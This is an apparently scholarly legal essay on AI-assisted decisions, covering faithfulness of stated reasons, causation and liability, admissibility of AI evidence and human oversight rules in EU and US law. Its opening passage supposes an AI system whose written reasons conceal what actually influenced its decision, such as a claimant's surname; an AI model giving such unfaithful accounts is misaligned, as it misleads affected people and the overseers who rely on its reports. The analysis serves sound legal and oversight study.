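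The faithfulness of stated reasons also matters more when the authority had a choice. Suppose a system refuses a housing claim because of the claimant's foreign surname, but the letter cites excess savings. If the statute excludes everyone with those savings, the council had to refuse anyway, and a correct justification is most of what the claimant needs. The surname's influence is still a serious problem, because the system may treat other people differently because of their surnames. If the council had discretion to make exceptions, the letter omits something a court would need to know, which is that the surname influenced the refusal.

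#### The reply that people rationalise too

Defenders of AI-generated reasons can answer that the reasons humans give for legal decisions have never reflected how they actually decided either. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that judges decide by hunch and put the logic into the opinion afterwards.

Later experiments suggest that judges may also miss some of what influences them. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked US magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on an obviously meritless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. The request was in effect a hint that the claim was worth less. The researchers didn't ask for written opinions, but a judge would be very unlikely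 to cite a meritless request as a reason for cutting an award by 29 percent.

This reply shows that perfect faithfulness can't be the legal standard, because no court would meet it, but it doesn't show that unfaithful reasons are harmless. The law has never relied on judges' stated reasons alone. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has to step aside, however good the judgment would have been, and several judges hear an important appeal partly because their quirks differ. If one AI system handled every claim in a country, it would apply the same hidden quirk to all of them, and an appeal to the same system would repeat it.

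People are also easier to question than AI systems. An official who gives false reasons can face cross-examination and may lose a job or go to prison. An AI system faces no such penalties, and when asked to explain a decision, it may simply generate another plausible answer.

In one respect, AI systems are easier to examine than people. Anyone with access to a system can run the same case twice, with and without a suspect detail, and compare the results, whereas a judge cannot forget a case and decide it again without the misleading request. For example, the 60 pages might never mention the family doctor's remark about a suspected liver problem, but if the recommended dose changes whenever a tester deletes the remark, the remark affected the recommendation.

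A council could do this with surnames before it started using a system. Because many systems give slightly different answers each time, it would need to run each version repeatedly. It would also have to guess what to delete. If a patient's file contains 400 facts, deleting each one in turn takes 400 comparisons, but deleting every pair takes 79,800. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test.

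### Telling people what would change the result

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. For example, a phone company might write that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

Such a statement is short, and most people can understand it. If the company gets it by rerunning the system, it also describes the system's behavior accurately, which no one can guarantee of the system's own account of its reasoning. The statement lets her correct a wrong address or wait another year. If it shows that a different surname or sex would have changed the result, it gives her evidence of discrimination.

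But the company chooses which changes to mention. With ten yes-or-no facts about a customer, there are 1,023 sets of changes it could try, and with 20 there are more than a million. Several may reverse the refusal. A company could truthfully tell her that a longer stay at her address would have been enough, without mentioning that a richer postcode would have been enough too. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to test certain facts every time and report any that matter.

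Expert-level reasoning raises a harder problem. Suppose the insurer writes to the patient that it would have paid for the standard dose if the patient's kidney function had been 45 instead of 41. The patient can ask for another blood test. If the result is 46, the dispute ends without anyone having to understand the 60 pages. But if the result is 41 again, the patient will want to know why the threshold is 45. The letter gives no reason, and the patient's specialist may think 35 would be safe.

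That disagreement is about medicine, and knowing what would change the result doesn't help settle it. The specialist could learn more from the insurer's records of how patients with kidney function between 35 and 45 fared on each dose. If there are few such patients, the specialist may also need the full reasoning and a week to check it. A right to a concise explanation doesn't fund that week of work. For large sums or serious treatments, legislators could instead give the patient a fresh decision by a specialist who hasn't seen the system's answer, as the French rule on appeals partly does. That would cost money. The specialist would also have to say what the system had missed, because overriding a more accurate system at every disagreement does more harm than good.

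## Proving fault and cause in court

People who sue over an injury usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. If either depends on how an AI system reached its answer, they may have to prove something that nobody knows, including the developer. Either side can also offer an AI system's conclusions as evidence. Courts test a human expert's conclusions by questioning the expert, which is much harder to do with software.

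### What would have happened without the fault

English and American courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's fault. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and sent word that they should see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died some hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent, but Barnett's widow lost because the hospital would probably not have found the poison and given an antidote in time.

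Suppose that in the dosing case, the developer carelessly trained its system on records in which some doses were in the wrong units. To win in negligence, the family would have to show that:

1. the faulty records led the system to recommend this dose;
2. the doctor would have given a different dose if the system had recommended one;
3. the different dose would have spared the patient.

Opacity mainly makes it harder to prove that the faulty records led to the recommendation. The doctor can testify about what they would have done, and courts work out what another treatment would have achieved in nearly every malpractice case. During a two-year lawsuit, a specialist can easily spend a week checking the 60 pages, much longer than the doctor had, and may well establish that the dose was wrong. But that wouldn't show that the faulty records caused the error, because the system makes mistakes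 for other reasons too.

A claim against the doctor has a different weakness. If the fault was failing to read the 60 pages, the family must show that reading them would probably have changed the dose. If an hour's reading catches only one error in ten, they lose for the same reason as Barnett's widow, even if the judge thinks the doctor should have read every page.

### The English exceptions

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its non-binding statement of July 2026, treats opacity as a familiar difficulty of proof and relies on exceptions that English judges have already made to the but-for test.

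One is material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust. His employer was at fault for some of the dust because it had not kept its extraction equipment clear, but it could not have prevented the rest. Nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust that the employer should have prevented. The House of Lords still found for him, because that dust had contributed more than negligibly to the disease.

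The other comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientists could not show whose asbestos was responsible, so every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords allowed the workers to sue any employer that had materially increased the risk.

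These exceptions would rarely help the family. Material contribution suits harm that builds up, and could apply if, for example, an overdose and an existing illness together damaged the patient's kidneys. But it wouldn't help the family show why the system chose the dose. Judges have mostly confined *Fairchild* to mesothelioma and a few similar situations.

A closer comparison is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). Hospital staff gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he became nearly blind. The oxygen could have caused this, but so could four conditions he had suffered from. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was the cause and ordered a new trial. Courts have seen this sort of uncertainty before, as the Taskforce rightly says, but they have often left the claimant to bear it.

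### Faults that raise the error rate

Some kinds of carelessness only make mistakes more common. Suppose a careful developer's system would make 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and a developer that skipped some testing has a system that makes 300. The carelessness caused the extra 100 mistakes, but nobody can say which ones they are. Each injured patient has a one in three chance of being among those 100, so all 300 would lose under the but-for test and the developer would pay nothing. If a careful developer's system would have made only 100 mistakes, each patient would have a two in three chance, and all 300 could win, including the 100 who would have been injured anyway.

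A claimant who relies on statistics alone needs to show that the fault more than doubled the risk. In 1995, a US appeals court applied this test to families who blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. The families lost partly because their experts had not shown that the drug more than doubled the risk.

Courts could instead award each patient a third of their loss. The House of Lords rejected that approach for medical injuries in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A hospital had taken five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and the delay deprived him of a 25 percent chance of a good recovery. He received nothing for the lost chance. Many American states, however, compensate patients for lost chances in malpractice cases.

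In the dosing case, the family's expert can run the patient's file through the system again, whereas nobody could rerun a Bendectin pregnancy without the drug. If the original version recommends the harmful dose in 95 runs out of 100, and a version trained on corrected records does so in four, the faulty records very probably caused the recommendation. This method doesn't require anyone to understand how either version works. However, the developer must still have the original version, and retraining a large model can be expensive. The method is less useful when the fault was a lack of testing, because the expert would have to guess what the tests would have revealed and how the developer would have responded.

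### Inferring carelessness from the accident

A claimant may also be unable to show what the defendant did wrong. American courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine comes from an English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had been careless, but the judges thought barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

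The claimant generally has to show that the accident is of a kind that doesn't normally happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct, even though he could not say which of them had hurt him.

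Most dosing errors would not support the inference, because even the most careful developer's system would make some. But if the system recommended a hundred times the maximum published dose, a jury could reasonably conclude that someone had left out a simple limit. *Ybarra* would help the family with the question of control, since the developer built the system, the hospital set it up and the doctor approved the dose. But the judges in *Ybarra* wanted to force testimony from people who probably knew something. In the dosing case, all three could testify honestly and the jury might still not learn why the system erred.

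### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further and changed who has to prove what. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, though a product substantially updated after that date can count as new.

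Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They can't claim for purely financial loss, so investors misled by a trading agent would have to rely on other laws.

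A developer of advisory software might argue that it supplies information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper over a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Courts will probably treat the dosing system differently, because it is itself software that hospitals buy to produce doses.

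The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help:

- A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to present it in an easily understandable way and must protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
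- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.
- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult, particularly for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the directive's preamble, machine learning is an example of technical complexity, and claimants shouldn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

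The family would therefore have little trouble showing excessive difficulty, but would also have to show that a defect was likely. The presumption may help more in some countries than in others. An Irish claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not, so showing that it is "likely" may not be much easier. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so the presumption would help a German claimant much more.

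The system's record would also count against the family. In the 1,000 hospital records used earlier, the system was right in 90 of its 110 disagreements with specialists, so before considering the injury, an unusual dose was probably correct. If the injury were five times as likely after a wrong dose as after a correct one, the odds that the dose was wrong would rise from 20:90 to 100:90, just better than even. Disclosure could raise those odds further by showing, for example, that the system often gets doses wrong for patients with kidney disease.

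Even a wrong dose might not prove a defect, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The developer would argue that nobody can expect perfection from a system that makes fewer mistakes than specialists. The family would reply that a patient is entitled to expect software not to recommend a harmful dose, and the directive doesn't settle which side is right.

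A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was on sale or still under the manufacturer's control. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions, an English judge examined the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive. The Authority knew that some blood was infected but could not then tell which bags. The judge held that the defence covers unknown risks and does not protect a producer that knows of a risk but can't tell which items have it. On that reasoning, the dosing developer would lose the defence, because it knew that about three recommendations in 100 were wrong. EU countries may also exclude the defence for some kinds of product.

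The directive does not cover claims against the doctor or a hospital that merely used the system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, if a claimant proved that a hospital had been careless, for example by ignoring the developer's instructions, and that this had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the carelessness influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

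### An expert who can be questioned

In US federal courts, ordinary witnesses generally describe what they saw or did, and experts may give opinions based on specialist knowledge. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

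The modern test comes from an earlier stage of the Bendectin litigation, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The Court thought the other side's lawyer could challenge shaky evidence that passed this screening by cross-examining the expert in front of the jury.

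The same approach works fairly well when an expert relies on AI. In a New York trust dispute in 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember the prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The court tried Copilot and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt, according to the papers for the May 2026 meeting of the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The judge found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

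Questioning can also show what an expert asked an AI system to do. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit against the manufacturer 3M over a fatal factory explosion. During pretrial questioning of 3M's expert, 3M's side produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30 percent of the fault on 3M. In Connecticut, a magistrate judge has ordered an expert in a case against Shell to hand over AI prompts, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it.

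These methods depend on having an expert to question. A police officer who reports a match from a facial recognition program may know nothing about how the program works. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, and judges apply a low threshold for authenticity. In a 2025 appeal, judges accepted a woman's account of an Apple AirTag tracking device although she could not explain how it worked. She had mailed the device to her own home and followed it to the house of a man who was later convicted of stealing mail.

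### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit this evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)", the four requirements for expert testimony. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

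Of the 59 people and organisations that commented, three supported the new rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that prosecutors often rely on police officers who don't know how their tools work. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, argued that Rule 702 rightly focuses on whether the evidence is valid and reliable, and that the new rule would stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by calling an unqualified witness. John Facciola, who has served as a magistrate judge, said that applying the Rule 702 factors is second nature to federal judges.

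Several lawyers who represent injured people feared that the rule's term "machine-generated" would cover dashcam videos, truck logs and even e-mails, making ordinary cases more expensive. Other critics thought the rule would make AI evidence easier to use, because it didn't require anyone to call an expert. The Justice Department saw little evidence of a real problem and worried that parties might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI tool and another to give an opinion based on it.

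Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, answered that the rule covered only output equivalent to expert testimony, and that it would add a hurdle where there was almost none. Both points seem right, but the boundary is less clear than he suggested. He called the AirTag appeal exactly the kind of case that shows the need for the rule. Yet a tracking device reports a location, much as a dashcam records a street, and critics were worried about everyday devices like these.

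The committee met again on 7 May 2026 and preferred a revised draft. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and requires a party to give notice before using such evidence. It also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, reported that it wanted to hear from technologists and litigators before publishing the rule again. The Justice Department's representative said that it would rather have no such rule. A federal public defender replied that this kind of evidence was already appearing in cases.

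National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in early June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, took no action on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and left it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which also included a rule on faked recordings.

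### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, a proposal summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as proof that it was true. A main reason is that the other side can't cross-examine the absent person. But the federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person, so nothing squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

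This wouldn't exclude all AI evidence, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions, and Bellin thinks they would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. The proposal is attractive because judges know the hearsay rules thoroughly and would not need to decide whether an output amounts to expert testimony. They would still have to decide what counts as AI, which was one of the main difficulties with Rule 707.

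The weakness is that hearsay rules encourage parties to bring the absent speaker to court, and no one can do that with an AI system. For this reason, Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't fit. Bellin could fairly reply that courts also admit statements by people who have died, if an exception applies. But the exceptions reflect ideas about when people are likely to be truthful or accurate. For example, courts admit some remarks made in the shock of an event, partly because the speaker has had little time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't help a judge assess a language model. Rule 807, a more flexible exception, depends on whether a statement has enough guarantees of trustworthiness. For AI output, a judge would presumably look at how often the system is right, as under Rule 707.

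In the dosing case, whether the 60 pages were hearsay would depend on why someone offered them as evidence. If the doctor wanted to show what they had read before deciding, the pages would not be hearsay under Bellin's definition, because their truth wouldn't matter. If the developer wanted to prove that the dose was correct, the pages would be hearsay, but the developer might rely on the exception for regularly kept records, which covers opinions and diagnoses and often lets in hospital files. The family would then have to persuade the judge that the pages were untrustworthy, so filing the AI system's output in the patient's record could make it easier to admit.

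### Whether error rates can replace cross-examination

In its draft note on Rule 707, Furman's committee said that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But the party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

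Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito take a stricter view in an article quoted in the committee's papers. They think that *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method that produced a result, and that nobody can do this for a neural network. They describe a system that learned to identify horses from a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse photographs. Its error rate would be misleadingly low on any test that used photographs from the same source. This is a good reason to insist that outsiders test systems with new data, but it doesn't show that testing can't work, since a few photographs of horses without the tag would have exposed the fault.

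Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept satisfactory independent testing in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no guaranteed explanation. Most people would choose the second. But an aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing on each flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 safely. The record seems reassuring partly because people already know a lot about aircraft, so a judge should want a much longer record for an unfamiliar AI system.

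A long record still can't do everything cross-examination does. Suppose a system reads scans correctly 99 times in 100, but in one case a technician uploaded the wrong patient's scan. Asking an expert which scan they looked at would reveal the mistake, while the system's error rate would not. Lawyers also use cross-examination to expose a witness's motives, as the 3M case shows. But a confident expert may impress a jury and still be wrong a third of the time, and few human experts could produce a measured error rate.

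Questioning the AI system itself is a poor substitute for cross-examining a witness, since it may only produce another plausible answer. The opposing side would learn more by rerunning the case with one fact changed at a time, as a council could do to test the influence of surnames. This would require access to the same version of the system, which companies may resist giving in order to protect trade secrets. The committee's draft note lists access for opponents and independent evaluators among the things a judge should consider. Together with questions to the people who chose the inputs, such tests would replace much of cross-examination, though the jury would not see a witness under pressure.

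The choice of error rate matters as much as its accuracy. If the developer in the dosing case cited the system's 97 percent record, the family could answer that it was right in only 82 percent of its disagreements with specialists. If the patient had kidney disease, the most relevant figure would be 25 percent, because the system was right in only five of the 20 disagreements about such patients. All three figures are accurate, though the last rests on few cases.

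A 75 percent chance that the dose was wrong would satisfy the ordinary civil standard, but courts are often reluctant to decide on statistics alone. In the Massachusetts case *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off course late at night. Only one company was licensed to run buses on that street, but it was not held liable because the court wanted more than a mathematical probability that the bus belonged to the company. In the dosing case, the family could add the specialist's week-long check of the 60 pages. That evidence would concern this patient's dose and could be tested by questioning the specialist.

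## Human oversight as a legal requirement

A specialist who spends a week on the 60 pages for a trial may find out what went wrong, but only after the patient has had the dose. To prevent such harm, lawmakers often require a person to be involved before an AI system's output takes effect, but they differ greatly on what that person must be able to do. The EU's AI Act assumes an overseer who knows the system's limits and can override it. EU data protection law assumes a person who really makes the decision. An American rule on medical software assumes a doctor who can review the reasons for its advice, and regulates the software more strictly if the doctor can't.

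### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that an outside body must assess before sale, including some medical devices. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. EU device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in a higher class, so the dosing system would almost certainly be high-risk.

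Article 13 requires the developer to build the system so that deployers can interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

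Article 14 describes the job itself. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the developer to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
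- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list doesn't require the overseer to establish that a particular answer is right. The Act requires that only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify each match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. People make mistakes with faces, but they can compare two pictures in a minute, while two doctors can't check 60 pages in a similar way even in an hour.

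The doctor in the dosing case could therefore satisfy Article 14 without understanding how the system chose the dose, as long as the doctor knew the system's limitations. Knowing that it gets 97 answers in 100 right isn't enough, because that figure doesn't show its poor record on patients with kidney disease. A doctor could oversee the system better after reading one page of results broken down by patient group than after reading all 60 pages without those results. This doctor has no such page, so the developer and the hospital have probably not done what the Act will require.

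The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because people can be aware of a bias and still have it, as the Pakistani trial of physicians trained in AI suggests. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a developer can't stop a hospital from asking one doctor to approve 30 doses an hour.

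Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight has any effect, with experiments, which cost more and have to suit the setting. A hospital could run such an experiment by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and counting how many of each its doctors reject. Both counts matter because doctors who catch most of the wrong doses can still create more mistakes than they correct, as the earlier override calculation showed. A hospital could therefore pass a checklist even though its overseers made patients slightly less safe. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, so that hospital would do better to tell its doctors when to override the system and when to accept its recommendations.

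### Later dates and a possible exemption

These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The second date covers medical devices, including the dosing system.

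A system already on the market when the duties take effect for it doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. If the developer started selling the dosing system in July 2028, hospitals could go on buying the same version for years, which gives the developer a reason not to improve it significantly.

Medical devices may become exempt from most of these duties. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit particular requirements, including those on oversight, where product law protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a broader proposal from December 2025, under which AI medical devices would no longer be subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could write specific rules for them later. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health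 committee backed removing duties that appear in both the AI Act and device law, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent testing, so it isn't neutral, but the proposal leaves open what a doctor overseeing the dosing system would have to be able to do.

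### A score that banks nearly always follow

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

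The rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under guidelines that EU data protection authorities last revised in 2018, having somebody click "approve" isn't enough to avoid it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute, which depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

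SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), arose after a lender received a negative report from SCHUFA about a woman and refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

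The judges held that the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's response counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The judges read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

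A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The court didn't specify how often a bank would have to depart from the score before the score no longer counted as the decision.

In the dosing case, the hospital would say its doctor decided. A court would probably agree, because the doctor was competent, had the authority to refuse and at least looked at the reasoning. The hospital also runs the system itself, so the gap between SCHUFA and the banks is less of a concern here. But if its doctors almost always gave the dose the system recommended, a patient could argue that the recommendation was the real decision.

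A high rate of agreement with a system would be poor evidence that people are deferring to it. In the hospital records used earlier, the system and the specialists chose the same dose for 890 of 1,000 patients. A doctor who ignored the system and made the same choices as the specialists would therefore match it 89 percent of the time. The hospital could tell whether doctors think for themselves only from the other 110 patients, and it would need to record each doctor's own choice before showing them the system's. Similarly, a bank's loan officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score may have good reasons of their own.

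The system was right for 90 of those 110 patients, so a sensible doctor with no further information would follow it every time. But doing so makes the doctor look less like a decision-maker under Article 22. The rule makes sense for loans and jobs, where people want someone to hear them out and correct wrong facts. It is harder to defend for a dose, because most patients presumably care much more about getting the right dose than about being heard.

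A hospital that wanted to rely openly on the system could ask for the patient's explicit consent, which the GDPR also accepts as a basis for automated decisions that use health data. A conscious patient could consent within the hour, but the right to contest the decision would be of little use after the injection.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The FDA generally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that it meets four criteria:

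1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when treating a particular patient.

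The fourth criterion comes closer to requiring comprehension than anything in the AI Act. But it concerns only what the software is meant to make possible, so the system doesn't become a device if a doctor never opens the 60 pages.

The FDA's non-binding guidance (2026) lists what professionals need for such a review. The developer should describe in plain language how it built and tested the software and on which patients, and the output should flag missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first so that readers aren't overloaded. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies counts as a device, partly because doctors can't see the full study reports.

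The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, such as a specific approved antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that such software "can be considered non-device", but Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules in these cases and hasn't changed its reading of the statute. The FDA also doesn't explain how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

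The FDA's preference for lists assumes that a doctor who sees several options will exercise more judgment. The experiment with US radiologists gives some reason to doubt this, since those who saw a ranked list repeated the model's wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

The other change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA excluded software for such decisions under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency there. The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is not. Covington thinks the overall approach is unchanged and notes that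 the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single journal article from 2004. The recent randomised trials would support that concern better, although they tested the effect of wrong advice, not of time pressure.

The dosing system clearly fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor has an hour for a review that takes a week. It probably fails the third as well. Specialists would probably have chosen a different dose, so the developer could hardly say that only one option was appropriate. The FDA would therefore treat the system as a device and could ask the developer for evidence that it works. That seems the right result, because the law doesn't rely on a check that the doctor can't make.

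The developer would have a better argument if the decision could wait a week, because it could then break the reasoning into steps, link every study and claim that a doctor can review it all. But language models produce this kind of material very easily, and a doctor who checked every line could still miss an influence that the system left out, such as the family doctor's remark about the liver. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

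### Overseers who take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required of them, and that the policies make matters worse because a government can point to its human overseers to justify using a faulty system.

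In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how overseers take the blame when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

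The doctor in the dosing case could easily end up in the same position. The hospital makes the doctor responsible for each dose, the doctor approves a mistake that nobody could have found in an hour, and the developer and the hospital both point to the approval.

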